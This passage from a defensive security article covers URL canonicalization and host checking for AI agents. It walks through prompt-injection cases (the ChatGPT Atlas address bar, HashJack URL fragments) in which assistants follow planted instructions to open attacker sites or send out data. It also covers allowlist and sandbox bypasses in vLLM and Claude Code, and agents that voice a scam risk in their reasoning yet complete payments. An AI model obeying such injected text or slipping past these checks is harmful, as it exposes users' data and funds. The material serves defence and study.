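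In *ScamWorld* (November 2026), the most recent study, Wu, Liu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, along with 53 legitimate ones for comparison, and gave agents ordinary tasks such as buying a product or booking a rental. They ran the same browsing agent on six models, each from a different company. The agent completed the payment or other final step on between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scam sites.

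When Wu and colleagues asked the agents whether each website was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them during a task. The wording of the request explains much of the gap between recognizing scams and avoiding them. Adding one sentence to the user's request to warn that some sites might be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested.

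Hiding the URL raised the deception rate by only two percentage points, and only 3.2% of the responses that flagged a scam cited the URL alone. The agents mostly relied on what the pages said, such as requests for a fee to release a prize or a deposit to a private individual. *FraudSMSWalker* (2026), a benchmark of 699 cases in which a text message leads to a webpage, hides the URL in its main test.

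These results can't replace the rates that Kong and colleagues reported. An agent in *ScamWorld* started on the scam site and could read its pages. A checker has to decide before the client contacts the site, when its only evidence is the address and any text that came with it. Current models notice a lot of fraud once they can see a page, but these results don't measure how reliably the models find the host in a misleading address.

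### Characters that look alike or don't appear

Kong and colleagues did not test one common disguise, a registered domain that itself looks like another. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical in most typefaces, but Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, gives them different numbers. Swapping one for the other therefore produces a separate domain, which someone else can register.

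The parser can tell look-alike letters apart more reliably than a person because it compares their numeric codes, so the Cyrillic name doesn't match an allowlist entry in Latin letters. Before looking up the name, the client converts it to an encoded form that starts with "xn--" and looks nothing like the original. Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox show users this form when a name mixes alphabets in a suspicious way. That rule is less likely to catch a name written entirely in look-alike letters from one alphabet.

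What a model receives for such a name depends on whether the assistant passes it text or a screenshot. As text, the two spellings normally produce different tokens, so the model has the information to tell them apart, though it may still respond as if it had read the familiar name. A screenshot shows the model the same shapes the user sees. The agents in *ScamWorld* received both a screenshot and the URL as text, which gives a model a chance to notice a mismatch but doesn't ensure that it compares the two.

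Unicode includes invisible characters that take up no space, some of which have legitimate uses in scripts such as Arabic. A person can't see them, but the tokenizer may pass them to the model as part of the text. A URL parser may remove them, encode them or reject the address, much as parsers differ over tabs and line breaks. The user, the model and the client can then each have a different version of the same string.

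Software makers can reduce these differences by cleaning the text before any component interprets it. Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, recommends normalizing spaces, capital letters, Unicode and look-alike characters before a browser decides what the user has typed. Ordinary Unicode normalization would not be enough, because it leaves Latin and Cyrillic letters distinct. A program also needs a table of look-alikes, which it should use to raise a warning rather than to replace letters, because replacing them could turn an untrusted domain into the trusted one and lead the program to approve it.

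### An address bar that also takes instructions

Jordà's advice came from a flaw in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI launched on October 21, 2025. The browser's address bar accepted both web addresses and requests to the assistant, so the browser had to determine which kind each entry was.

Jordà, writing for the security company NeuralTrust, described a string that began like a web address but contained a small error and ended with instructions in plain English. A user who saw the beginning would take it for a link. The browser's URL check rejected the string as an address because of the error. Most browsers would then run a web search, but according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*, Atlas by default sent plain text to ChatGPT, which treated the string as a request from the user.

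The user had to put the string into the address bar, for example by pasting it after clicking a "copy link" button on an attacker's page. In the demonstration, the assistant followed the hidden instructions and opened NeuralTrust's website. Jordà also described a possible attack in which the assistant would delete files from the user's online storage.

A conventional URL checker stops the request when it rejects an address. Atlas correctly rejected the string as a URL, but then passed it to the assistant as the user's own words. This was dangerous because the assistant could do more than open a page, and it had less reason to distrust text from the user than instructions on a webpage.

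NeuralTrust disclosed the flaw on October 24, the same day it found it, so OpenAI had no time to prepare a fix. SC Media's report included no specific reply from OpenAI, only the general safeguards the company had described at launch: the agent could not run code, download files or install extensions, it paused on banking and other sensitive sites, and users could run it while logged out. None of these would have stopped the assistant from opening a site chosen by the attacker.

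OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, which run to March 10, 2026, list no fix for this flaw. Several entries list only "bug fixes", so OpenAI may have fixed it without announcing it. In January the company added an "auto" mode that chose between ChatGPT and Google based on the user's query. That may have changed where some rejected text went, but OpenAI didn't describe it there as a security measure. The question no longer has much practical importance for Atlas, because OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that the browser would stop working on August 9, 2026, and that its agent functions would move into ChatGPT and Codex.

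The design problem remains for any product with a combined box. Jordà recommends that the browser refuse an ambiguous address instead of treating it as a request, and that users choose explicitly between visiting a site and asking the assistant. Another recommendation, to strip natural-language instructions out of anything that resembles a URL, looks less dependable. Many sites put an article's headline in its address, so a program would have to guess which words are instructions, whereas an explicit choice by the user removes the need to guess.

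### A fragment that the assistant reads

In the second case, the address was valid and led to the site it named. Simonovich (2025) showed in *HashJack* that several browser assistants could pick up instructions from the fragment, the part of a URL after the "#".

Browsers don't send the fragment to the server, but the assistants in these browsers received the full URL in their context. An attacker could add instructions as a fragment to a genuine bank's URL and send the link to a customer. The bank's page loaded normally. When the customer asked the assistant a question, the model read the instructions along with the page and could follow them.

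Nobody had tampered with the site. Its server never received the instructions, and security equipment that inspects network traffic could not detect them. A checker would have correctly approved the address, since the fragment does not affect the destination. All the components identified the same starting point for the fragment, but the browser treated it as a position on the page while the model treated it as text to be understood. Lan and colleagues call the underlying problem "context flattening", meaning that the assistant places untrusted material in the same sequence as the user's instructions, and the model has a limited ability to distinguish them.

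Simonovich, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, tested three assistants in detail. The consequences depended on what each assistant could do.

| Assistant | Effect in the tests | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | showed false text and links, and sent user data to an outside address in the background | final fix on November 18, 2025 |
| Microsoft's Copilot for Edge | showed false text and links, but asked for confirmation before opening a link | fix reported on October 27, 2025 |
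| Google's Gemini for Chrome | showed false text, and often turned links into Google searches | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)"; unresolved on November 25, 2025 |

The same instructions did not work in Claude for Chrome or in Atlas. Simonovich doesn't explain why. Those products may have left the fragment out, or their models may have ignored it.

The vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. The service that handled Perplexity's reports first closed the case because it saw no security impact, then reopened it, and in October rated it critical. Microsoft confirmed the problem within about three weeks and said it had also looked for variants. Google reproduced the behavior within two days but rated it low severity. That rating is easier to understand for an assistant that can only display text, because the attacker still has to persuade the user to act, but it would be hard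 to defend for one like Comet, which could send data by itself.

A browser could block instructions in the fragment by removing it before giving the address to the model. The assistant would lose little information, though it might not know which section of a long page the user had opened. This would not block instructions in the path or the query, which the server needs and the model may also see.

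### What a model's opinion of a link can do

Given these results, a model's statement about where a link leads can inform the user, but it can't serve as the access check. The check has to use the host that the client will actually contact.

The strongest reason is that an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model wrongly approves 1% of malicious links, roughly the best rate that Litvak measured for GPT-4o mini. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to give similar answers to similar links, but attackers can improve their chances by learning from failures. In the study by Kong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted almost none of the first disguised links for package tracking, but 34% after the rewriting. Rewriting a link's path does not change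 the host that a correct parser extracts.

A model's opinion may also not control what the agent does. Wu and colleagues found that in 45% of the episodes in which a scam site deceived an agent, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. The concern often appeared only in the model's reasoning and not in its responses, where a monitor might have looked for it. The agents usually justified going ahead by citing the user's request.

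Even if a model judges an address correctly, its judgment does not establish which server the client will contact. A model in place of the Log4j checker could have read the host just as correctly, and the lookup code would still have contacted the attacker's server. An address can also influence the model judging it, as Kong and colleagues showed by putting phrases into paths.

There is still a good case for involving the model, because a parser can report that a host is `example.net` but can't tell that the page there imitates a bank. An allowlist avoids the problem by refusing everything unfamiliar, but this is impractical for an assistant that needs more than a few sites, such as one that shops or does research across the open web. Lists of known malicious sites leave large gaps. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites,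 with an average delay of 4.5 days. Many of the phishing pages that Litvak used were on shared services such as Google Docs and GitHub Pages, whose hosts an operator might have on an allowlist. A parser would identify the host of such a page correctly, but that is of little use in detecting the fraud, which a model that reads the page may notice.

An operator can get this benefit by letting the model block requests but never approve one that the parser-based check has refused. A mistaken approval by the model then leaves the system no worse off than without the model, but a mistaken refusal keeps the user from a legitimate page. Litvak found that the same addition to the prompt raised the false-alarm rate by 2.6 percentage points in one model and by 65 in another, so an operator would have to measure the rate for the particular model and prompt.

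Some phishing detectors already combine the two kinds of evidence. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes earlier systems, PhishLLM and PhishIntention, that use a model to recognize which brand a page claims to represent and then check whether the domain belongs to that brand. Recognizing the brand takes judgment that a parser lacks. The check needs the right domain, which a program should extract from the address the client actually used.

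If an assistant tells the user that a link leads to a particular bank, the host displayed next to that statement should also come from the parser, not from the model's text. Otherwise the user has only the model's reading to go by. If the link loads automatically when the answer appears, the user has no chance to compare the two readings before it loads.

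## Putting an address into canonical form before judging it

After a parser extracts the host from an address, a checker still has to compare the result with a list of permitted destinations, and one address can have many equivalent spellings. `HTTP://Example.COM:80/` and `http://example.com` lead to the same page, but a character-by-character comparison would not match them. Canonicalization converts equivalent spellings to one agreed spelling, called the canonical form, so that a plain comparison gives the right answer.

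Canonicalization can't be perfect because, as Berners-Lee points out, software can't establish whether two addresses identify the same resource unless it knows or controls both. Comparison methods should therefore "minimize false negatives while strictly avoiding false positives", which means missing a match is better than reporting a false one. This suits an allowlist but not a blocklist, where a missed match lets a forbidden request through.

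### The steps in order

A checker can canonicalize and judge an address in seven steps:

1. Undo the encoding that carried the address, once. If the tool call arrived as JSON, decode JSON's escape sequences and keep the resulting string. Leave percent-encoding alone, because it is part of the URL.
2. Parse the string under one chosen standard. If the address is relative, combine it with the address of its page first.
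3. Refuse the address if the parser reports a failure, or if the host or another part that the request needs is missing.
4. Normalize the parts by the rules of the same standard.
5. Write the parts out as a new string.
6. Parse the new string and write it out again. Refuse the address if the second result differs from the first.
7. Apply the policy to the parts of the new string, and give the client that string instead of the original.

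A parser that follows the WHATWG standard does most of steps 2 to 4 in one pass, because it normalizes the address as it parses it. Under RFC 3986, normalization is a separate operation, and a library may offer only part of it.

Step 6 is a consistency test in which the program checks whether C(C(s)) = C(s), where C(s) is the string it gets by parsing, normalizing and writing out s. The test takes little extra time. Nizipli and Lemire put the average time to parse one URL at about four microseconds in a system like Node.js.

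The WHATWG standard has a rule for one case that would otherwise fail this test. Some addresses have no host and a path that begins with two slashes. Since a double slash normally introduces a host, such an address could gain one when a program wrote it out and parsed it again. The standard prevents this by adding a dot segment before the path when the URL is written out. Passing the test shows only that one implementation is consistent with itself, so another parser may still read the same string differently.

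In step 7, the checker should canonicalize the allowlist entries in the same way as the request before comparing them. The WHATWG standard recommends basing security decisions on the origin, which for a web address is the scheme, host and port. It advises against rules based on the path, though some operators will need them. Such a rule should compare whole path segments, because the text `/foobar` starts with `/foo` even though the two paths are unrelated.

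### Why an early check fails

A program that checks an address before canonicalizing it has a flaw that MITRE lists as *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize". The entry's example is a Java program that accepts a file path only if it starts with the name of a safe folder. An attacker can supply a path that starts with that name, followed by a double-dot segment, which means "go up one level". The path passes the check, but canonicalization then removes both the folder's name and the double dot, so the program returns a location outside the safe folder.

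The rule was correct, but the faulty program applied it to a different string from the one it returned. The corrected program applies the rule to the canonical path and returns that path.

Percent-encoding causes the same problem. MITRE lists a product that searched addresses for forbidden characters before decoding them, so it missed any characters that were encoded. Even if the checker canonicalizes an address properly, any later component that trims, decodes or repairs it can bring the flaw back.

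An early check can also refuse legitimate requests. If the allowlist contains `docs.example.com` and a model writes the name with capital letters, a plain comparison fails. After many such refusals, an operator may be tempted to accept any address that contains the permitted name, which would be far worse because it would let in disguised addresses.

In *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes* (2013), the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's overall design, warned more generally about parties to a security decision comparing identifiers by different algorithms. The resulting failures can range from denial of service to elevation of privilege, in which someone gains rights they should not have. Refusing a capitalized host is a mild case of denial of service, and the escape from the safe folder is closer to elevation of privilege.

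### The normalization rules

The two standards agree on much of what normalization should do to a web address, but not on all of it.

| Matter | RFC 3986 | WHATWG |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case | lowercase for the scheme and host, uppercase for the digits in percent-encoding | lowercase for the scheme and host; percent-encoding in the path stays as written |
| Default port | drop it, under the scheme's own rules | drop it while parsing |
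| Empty path | replace it with `/` | replace it with `/` |
| Dot segments | remove them | remove them, including percent-encoded ones |
| Percent-encoding | decode letters, digits and four marks: hyphen, period, underscore and tilde | decode the host, but not the path or query |
| Host names in other scripts | leave the conversion to a separate library | convert them to the encoded form that DNS uses |
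| IPv4 addresses | allow four decimal numbers only | rewrite other numeric forms as four decimal numbers |
| IPv6 addresses | use lowercase | use lowercase and shorten runs of zeros |

The rules for lowercasing an address don't extend to the path, because paths are normally case-sensitive. A program that lowercases the whole address may change one file's name into another's.

Percent-encoding needs the most care. Berners-Lee calls letters, digits and the four marks in the table "unreserved". A program can decode these at any time without changing the meaning of the address. Decoding a delimiter can change the meaning, so a normalizer must leave an encoded slash alone.

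The order of the rules also matters. A period is an unreserved character, so an RFC-based normalizer decodes %2E to a period. If the normalizer removes dot segments before decoding, the decoding can leave a new dot segment in the path. Decoding first avoids this. The second parse in step 6 would also catch the mistake, because it would remove the new segment and produce a different string.

Hosts have a similar problem. Unicode contains several versions of the ordinary digits, such as circled ones, and converting an international name turns these into plain digits. The WHATWG parser therefore decodes the host, converts it, and only then tests whether it is an IPv4 address. A checker that runs the test before the conversion can mistake a numeric address for a name. Berners-Lee advises programs that filter IP addresses to compare the addresses' numeric values rather than the beginning or end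 of the text.

Many accented letters can also be written in two ways in Unicode. For example, "é" can be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. The WHATWG conversion merges the two spellings in a host. The parser only encodes the bytes it receives in a path, so the first spelling becomes `%C3%A9` and the second becomes `e%CC%81`. These are different paths under the standard, but some file systems treat them as the same name.

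Berners-Lee warns that file systems give special meanings to various characters and device names, too many for a standard to list, and asks programmers to research the ones they use. A checker outside the server usually can't know which file system the server uses, which is another reason to be wary of rules based on the path.

Some spellings stay distinct even though they usually lead to the same machine. Under the WHATWG rules, `example.com` and `example.com.`, with a final period, are different hosts, so a list of forbidden hosts needs both.

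### One address with two canonical forms

The address `HTTP://Example.COM:80/a/./b/../c%7Ed` is harmless and valid under both standards, and normalizing it uses most of the common rules. In this address, `%7E` encodes the tilde, `~`.

| Step | RFC 3986 | WHATWG |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase the scheme and host | `http://example.com:80/a/./b/../c%7Ed` | `http://example.com:80/a/./b/../c%7Ed` |
| Drop the default port | `http://example.com/a/./b/../c%7Ed` | `http://example.com/a/./b/../c%7Ed` |
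| Decode unreserved characters in the path | `http://example.com/a/./b/../c~d` | no such step |
| Remove dot segments | `http://example.com/a/c~d` | `http://example.com/a/c%7Ed` |

The single dot means "stay here", so it disappears. The double dot removes the segment `b` before it. The two results differ in the tilde, which is encoded in the WHATWG result but not in the RFC one.

Both results are correct. Berners-Lee uses the tilde, which older software often encoded, as an example of a character that programs can decode without changing how software interprets the address. The WHATWG parser percent-encodes characters in a path where necessary but never decodes existing percent-encoding. The WHATWG standard compares URLs by their written form, so `c~d` and `c%7Ed` are different URLs under its rules but equivalent under RFC 3986.

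Each result also passes the consistency test under its own standard. But if a program parses the WHATWG result under RFC 3986 and normalizes it, the result changes to `c~d`. A log or policy that describes an address as "canonical" is therefore incomplete unless it names the standard.

Even naming RFC 3986 doesn't fully determine the canonical form, because the standard describes a series of increasingly thorough normalization methods. Rules based on syntax alone lowercase the host, decode the tilde and remove the dot segments. The next method also uses the scheme's default port, so it drops `:80` from an `http` address. A library that applies only the syntax rules will keep the port.

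The highest level of normalization is unsuitable for a checker because it relies on contacting the site, and a checker has to decide before anyone does that. Search engines, for example, sometimes contact a site, notice that an address redirects to the same address with a slash added, and treat the two as equivalent from then on.

In this example the host and port are the same under both standards, so an allowlist of hosts would give the same result under either, but a rule about the path might not. If an operator forbids `/a/c~d` and the checker uses WHATWG rules, a request for `/a/c%7Ed` doesn't match the forbidden path, but the server will probably decode it and return the same page. To prevent this, the checker can follow Berners-Lee's order for security checks by splitting the path into segments, decoding each segment once, and then comparing the decoded values.

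### Repairing odd input or refusing it

Step 3 requires deciding what counts as malformed. The long tradition on the internet is to be tolerant. Thomson (2018), in *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, quotes Jon Postel, an early editor of the internet's standards: "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send." Thomson accepts that this approach helps different programs work together, but argues that it can do harm in the long term.

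The draft led to an IAB document, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), which recommends continuing to maintain a protocol after its release by changing both the specification and the software to reduce ambiguity. URLs have had maintenance of a kind, but from two groups working separately. An operator can't fix that and has to choose a policy for the addresses that arrive today.

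The WHATWG standard is mostly tolerant. It lists 31 kinds of validation error, of which 17 always stop the parser, two stop it only in some cases, and 12 never stop it. Those 12 include backslashes in place of slashes, missing slashes after the scheme, percent-encoding in the host, and hexadecimal numbers in an IPv4 address. These are largely the same oddities that researchers have used to make parsers disagree.

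The argument for repairing imperfect addresses is compatibility, which is also the reason browser makers give. Refusing every imperfect address would break links that people can open in their browsers today, and users would probably blame the assistant.

There seems to be no published measurement of how many links a strict rule would break. An operator could estimate the number by spending a few weeks logging the addresses the rule would refuse, while still allowing them.

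Repairing addresses weakens security because each kind of repair adds another spelling that leads to the same destination. This does little harm if every component receives the repaired string, since the original is no longer used. But if one component repairs the address and another receives the original, they may contact different machines. Refusing addresses that need repair is safer when the operator can't be sure that every component uses the repaired string.

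For addresses that a model writes itself, strict refusal looks like the better default. The framework can return an error, and the model can usually produce an ordinary spelling on its next attempt. The new address must go through the procedure again, because the model may have changed more than the spelling. The case for refusal is weaker when the model copies a link from a web page, because the page's author made the mistake and the model cannot determine what the author meant.

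A checker that refuses the 12 tolerated errors can detect user information in the parsed record, but it can't detect backslashes or tabs there because the parser has already replaced or removed them. Few parsers report validation errors, so the checker usually has to look for these characters in the original string. Filtering unparsed text is an unreliable way to approve addresses, but it is safe to use as an additional reason to refuse them.

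### When canonicalization itself goes wrong

A program that decodes an address too many times can turn it into a different address. Suppose a file's name contains the literal characters `%7E`. To put that name in a URL, the writer has to encode the percent sign as `%25`, which gives `%257E`. Decoding this once recovers the name, but decoding it again changes `%7E` to a tilde, which gives the name of a different file.

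Some programmers try to defeat attackers by decoding an address until it stops changing, but if the server decodes only once, the checker has judged a name that the server will never use. MITRE lists double decoding as a separate weakness, CWE-174. The consistency test in step 6 avoids double decoding because an RFC-based normalizer decodes only unreserved characters. The percent sign is not one of them, so `%25` stays encoded every time the normalizer runs.

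Normalization can also discard a difference that matters to another program. A URL normalizer might remove a question mark with nothing after it, although Berners-Lee warns against assuming that the two addresses are equivalent. The consequences have been more serious in XML, a text format for structured data, where login systems rely on canonicalization to check signatures.

The Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) is a common format for letting a company's employees sign in once and use several services. An identity provider sends each service a signed XML message containing the user's name. The message often passes through the user's browser, so the signature has to prevent the user from changing it. Securing's *CVE-2025-54419* explains that XML can express the same content in many ways, so both sides convert the message to one standard form before they hash and sign it.

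Okta's *A Breakdown of the New SAML Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2018) describes how converting a SAML message to canonical form lost information. Most of the canonicalization methods ignored comments, so adding a comment to a signed message left its signature valid. But a comment in the middle of a user's name could change how a program read the name. The signature check and the login code then used different names, even though the cryptography was intact.

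### The ruby-saml signature flaws

In March 2025, GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* described two flaws in ruby-saml, a library that adds SAML login to Ruby programs. An attacker needed only one valid signature made with an organization's key to sign in as anyone in that organization. An ordinary user could take such a signature from their own login message. GitHub had been considering using the library and had invited outside researchers to examine it. It also found a vulnerable installation in GitLab.

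A SAML signature covers the user's details only indirectly, through a small block of data that contains a hash, a short value computed from the message. A program has to check both that the signature matches the block and that the hash in the block matches the message.

The library used two XML parsers. Nokogiri found and canonicalized the block and the message, while REXML extracted the signature and the expected hash. A specially built document could make the two parsers find different signature elements. Two unrelated comparisons then succeeded, because the genuine signature matched a genuine block and the forged message matched a hash that nobody had signed.

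Only one of the two parsers canonicalized anything here, unlike in the tilde case, where two canonical forms conflicted. The canonical text came from one parser's reading of the document, and the values to compare it with came from the other's. Canonicalization can't correct this, because the parsers disagreed about which part of the input to canonicalize.

GitHub considered the missing link between the two comparisons a deeper problem than the second parser. The library had already extracted the block and checked its signature. If it had taken the hash from that same block, this attack would have failed even with both parsers. A URL checker makes the same mistake if it canonicalizes an address, approves the result, and then lets the program read the host from the original string.

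Nokogiri had recorded parsing errors that the library never checked. Checking them would have stopped at least one of the known attacks, but it would not have resolved the underlying disagreement between the parsers. One early idea was to remove a parser, but that would have broken programs that depended on the library's existing behavior. The fix released on March 12, 2025, kept both parsers.

Two more advisories followed that December, covering versions up to 1.12.4. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) reports that the fix for one of the March flaws was incomplete, so the two parsers could still build entirely different structures from the same document. Version 1.18.0 was not affected.

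The other advisory concerned canonicalization itself. According to *CVE-2025-66568 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the software that Nokogiri used for this step could return an empty string when given invalid XML. The library then hashed the empty string as if canonicalization had succeeded. A URL checker that accepts an empty host makes the same mistake. It should treat an empty result from the parser or normalizer as an error and refuse the request.

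## Checking the destination that will actually be contacted

Checking a canonical address helps only if the client then contacts that address. The client may instead receive the original string and parse it differently, look up the host again and get a different address, or follow a redirect to an unchecked one. Flaws reported in 2026 in vLLM and Claude Code, two widely used AI programs, show how software can approve one host and contact another.

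### vLLM's allowlist and its two repairs

Companies use vLLM to run language models on their own servers. Some of these models accept images, audio and video. If a user sends a file's address instead of the file itself, vLLM downloads the file. The address comes from the user rather than the model, but the checker's task is the same as in a tool call.

At first, vLLM did not check which hosts these downloads contacted. *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an October entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, reported that this left the download code vulnerable to SSRF. The project responded by adding an allowlist of domains.

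In January 2026 the project disclosed CVE-2026-24779, a way around the allowlist. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020*, which reproduces the advisory, traces the flaw to two parsers that treat backslashes differently. The checker extracted the host with `urlparse`, from Python's built-in urllib library, while the client used the requests library, which relies on urllib3's parser. According to the advisory, one parser follows RFC 3986 and the other follows the WHATWG standard.

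Tests by Ajmani and colleagues show that when an address contains a backslash and later an at-sign, urllib takes the name after the at-sign as the host, while urllib3 takes the name before the backslash. The checker could therefore find a permitted host while the client contacted a machine inside the company's network. According to the advisory, an attacker could use this to scan the network, reach other services, or make a management service act on false performance figures.

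The first repair switched the checker to urllib3's parser, so the checker and requests parsed every address with the same code. But vLLM also has an asynchronous download method that uses the aiohttp client, which parses addresses with a third library, yarl. In vLLM's source code from this period, both methods check the host and then pass the original string to their client.

A second advisory, published on March 9, 2026, reported the resulting vulnerability as CVE-2026-25960. According to OSV's *GHSA-v359-jj2v-j536* (2026), yarl treats everything before the at-sign, including the backslash, as user information and takes the host from what follows. The checker and the asynchronous client could therefore still find different hosts in the same address. This time, an attacker would put the permitted host before the backslash and the target host after the at-sign, reversing the earlier order.

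| Stage | Host found by the checker | Host contacted by requests | Host contacted by aiohttp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | after the at-sign (urllib) | before the backslash (urllib3) | after the at-sign (yarl) |
| After the first repair | before the backslash (urllib3) | before the backslash (urllib3) | after the at-sign (yarl) |
| After the second repair | before the backslash (urllib3) | the host the checker found | the host the checker found |

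The January advisory names both download methods as vulnerable but explains the vulnerability only for the one that uses requests. If yarl already handled backslashes this way in January, the asynchronous client and the checker parsed such addresses the same way until the first repair introduced a difference.

vLLM's code after the second repair still checks the host with urllib3, but both methods now give the client the address as urllib3 writes it out. In the rewritten address, an ordinary slash follows the host, and the backslash appears in the path in percent-encoded form. yarl still parses this string, but it ends the host at the slash, as urllib3 does. The first repair worked only where the checker and the client shared a parser. The second requires them to agree only about the tidy addresses that urllib3 produces, which is much easier to achieve.

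The protection still depends on urllib3 never writing out an address that yarl would split differently. vLLM could remove that dependence by comparing the host the client parsed with the approved host and refusing the request if they differ.

The records conflict on which release first contained the January repair. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives 0.14.1 in *CVE-2026-24779 Detail*, as does OSV. But NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail* (2026) gives 0.15.1, and the March advisory lists only 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 as affected. A copy of the 0.15.1 release notes on the website FList lists two security items, both updates to other libraries, and doesn't mention the repair. The evidence therefore favors 0.14.1. If that is right, 0.14.1 and 0.15.0 probably had the asynchronous flaw too, although the March advisory leaves them out. Either way, 0.17.0 is the first release with both repairs,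 so operators should treat every earlier version as vulnerable.

These records contain no evidence of attacks on real systems. In OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026), an assessment from January 28 lists a proof of concept for the first flaw. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026), an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation of the second. Each assessment dates from the day after NVD published the flaw, so it provides little evidence of what happened later.

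Even with correct parsing, vLLM's check compares only the host, so it allows requests to any port on a permitted machine. It also runs only if the operator has listed at least one domain, so an operator who leaves the list empty to block all downloads would instead allow them from anywhere.

### A wrong comparison and a truncated name

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had a flaw in which the checker compared the wrong part of an address. In another flaw, the checker compared the correct part of a name, but the operating system then cut the name short.

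NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, published on February 3, 2026, describes a flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could fetch pages from a list of trusted domains, such as the site of Python's documentation, without asking the user. To recognize these domains, it checked only how a string began, so an attacker could pass the check with a host name that started with a trusted site's full name. Claude Code might then contact the attacker's server automatically, and the request could carry private data.

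The checker failed because it did not compare the whole host, not because the parsers disagreed. The client contacted the host that any ordinary parser would have found. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111. The safest comparison requires the parsed host to equal a permitted name exactly. If a policy also permits subdomains, a host may also pass if it ends with a period followed by the permitted name. Without the period, `notexample.com` would pass as a subdomain of `example.com`.

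The other flaw affected Claude Code's network sandbox, which sends all outgoing traffic through a local proxy that allows connections only to hosts on an allowlist. Researcher Aonan Guan, who disclosed the flaw in May 2026, found that the proxy accepted host names containing a null character. As SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* explains, the filter compared the end of the whole name with the allowlist and found a permitted domain. The operating system, however, treated the null character as the end of the name and connected to the host named before it.

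This was a very old kind of parser disagreement. The certificate authority in the example from Sassaman and colleagues made the same mistake. Comparing the end of a domain name is a sound rule, so a stricter allowlist would not have helped if it still permitted any subdomains. A checker can prevent the problem by refusing host names that contain invalid characters, then passing on only the name it has checked.

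Guan and Anthropic give different dates for the repair. Guan says the flaw was present from October 20, 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, until version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found the flaw. It said the repair appeared in a public code repository on March 27 and shipped in version 2.1.88 on March 31, three days before Guan's report. By either account, users were exposed for more than five months, and version 2.1.90 is free of the flaw.

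Anthropic marked Guan's report as a duplicate. Guan objected that the company had not assigned a CVE identifier, the standard number for a publicly known flaw, or mentioned the fix in its release notes. Anthropic's timeline is a fair answer to who found the flaw first, but it does not explain why users received no notice. Without an identifier, tools that compare installed software with lists of known flaws have nothing to match, and companies can't easily tell whether to examine their old traffic.

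Guan raised a similar complaint about an earlier sandbox flaw, CVE-2025-66479, which another researcher had found. A setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it until an update on November 26, 2025. Anthropic assigned the CVE to an underlying library, and Guan argued that most Claude Code users did not know the library existed.

An attacker would still need a way to make the agent request a strange host name. Guan suggested prompt injection, and had recently shown that GitHub comments could hijack several coding agents, including one of Anthropic's. Together, the two flaws could have let an attacker send out passwords and other credentials through a proxy that the operator had installed to prevent this.

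### Redirects and changing DNS answers

Even if the checker and the client agree on the host, the client may connect to a different machine. One cause is a redirect, which many clients follow automatically. A check that covers only the first address fails if a permitted site has an open redirect of the kind Claroty and Snyk reported.

vLLM's later code has this limitation. It checks the domain once, before the first request, and leaves a separate setting to determine whether the client follows redirects. An operator who relies on the allowlist should turn redirects off unless every permitted site is known to redirect only to permitted addresses.

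Refusing all redirects is the simplest policy, but it breaks many ordinary links, because sites use redirects to move visitors from `http` to `https` or from an old page to a new one. The alternative is to stop the client from following redirects automatically and check each new address as if it were a new request. Some redirects make the client resend the request's body, so an unchecked redirect can send the user's data to the wrong machine.

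The other cause is a DNS answer that changes between the check and the request. Suppose an operator lets an assistant visit any public website but no internal machine. The checker looks up the host, receives a public address and approves the request. The client then looks up the same host and receives an internal address. Whoever controls the domain also controls its DNS answers and can set them to expire within seconds. Security researchers call this attack DNS rebinding. Tsai used a change of this kind against MyBB, whose checker and client looked up the host separately.

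Canonicalization can't prevent DNS rebinding, because the host name stays the same throughout. The program has to "pin" the address, which means connecting to the numeric address it has already checked instead of looking up the name again. A complete check could work as follows:

1. Canonicalize the URL and apply the policy to its scheme, host and port.
2. Look up the host once. Refuse the request if any of the numeric addresses falls in a forbidden range.
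3. Connect to one of those numeric addresses without another lookup.
4. Keep using the host name in the request and when verifying the server's certificate.
5. If the server replies with a redirect, return to step 1 with the new address, and stop after a small number of redirects.

Step 2 has to cover every address the client might use, because a host often has several and a client may try another if the first doesn't respond. The forbidden ranges should include the machine's own address, private networks, and the addresses where many cloud providers supply a server's credentials. Step 4 matters because many sites can share one numeric address. The server needs the host name to choose the right site, and an `https` client needs it to check the certificate.

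Even without pinning, `https` gives some protection against DNS rebinding that plain `http` doesn't, because the client checks the server's certificate and an internal machine normally can't present a valid one for the attacker's domain.

DNS rebinding is a smaller risk for an operator with a short allowlist, because the attacker would have to control a permitted domain's DNS. It matters most for assistants that can browse the open web, where anyone can register a domain and choose which IP addresses it resolves to.

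### Checking where the connection is made

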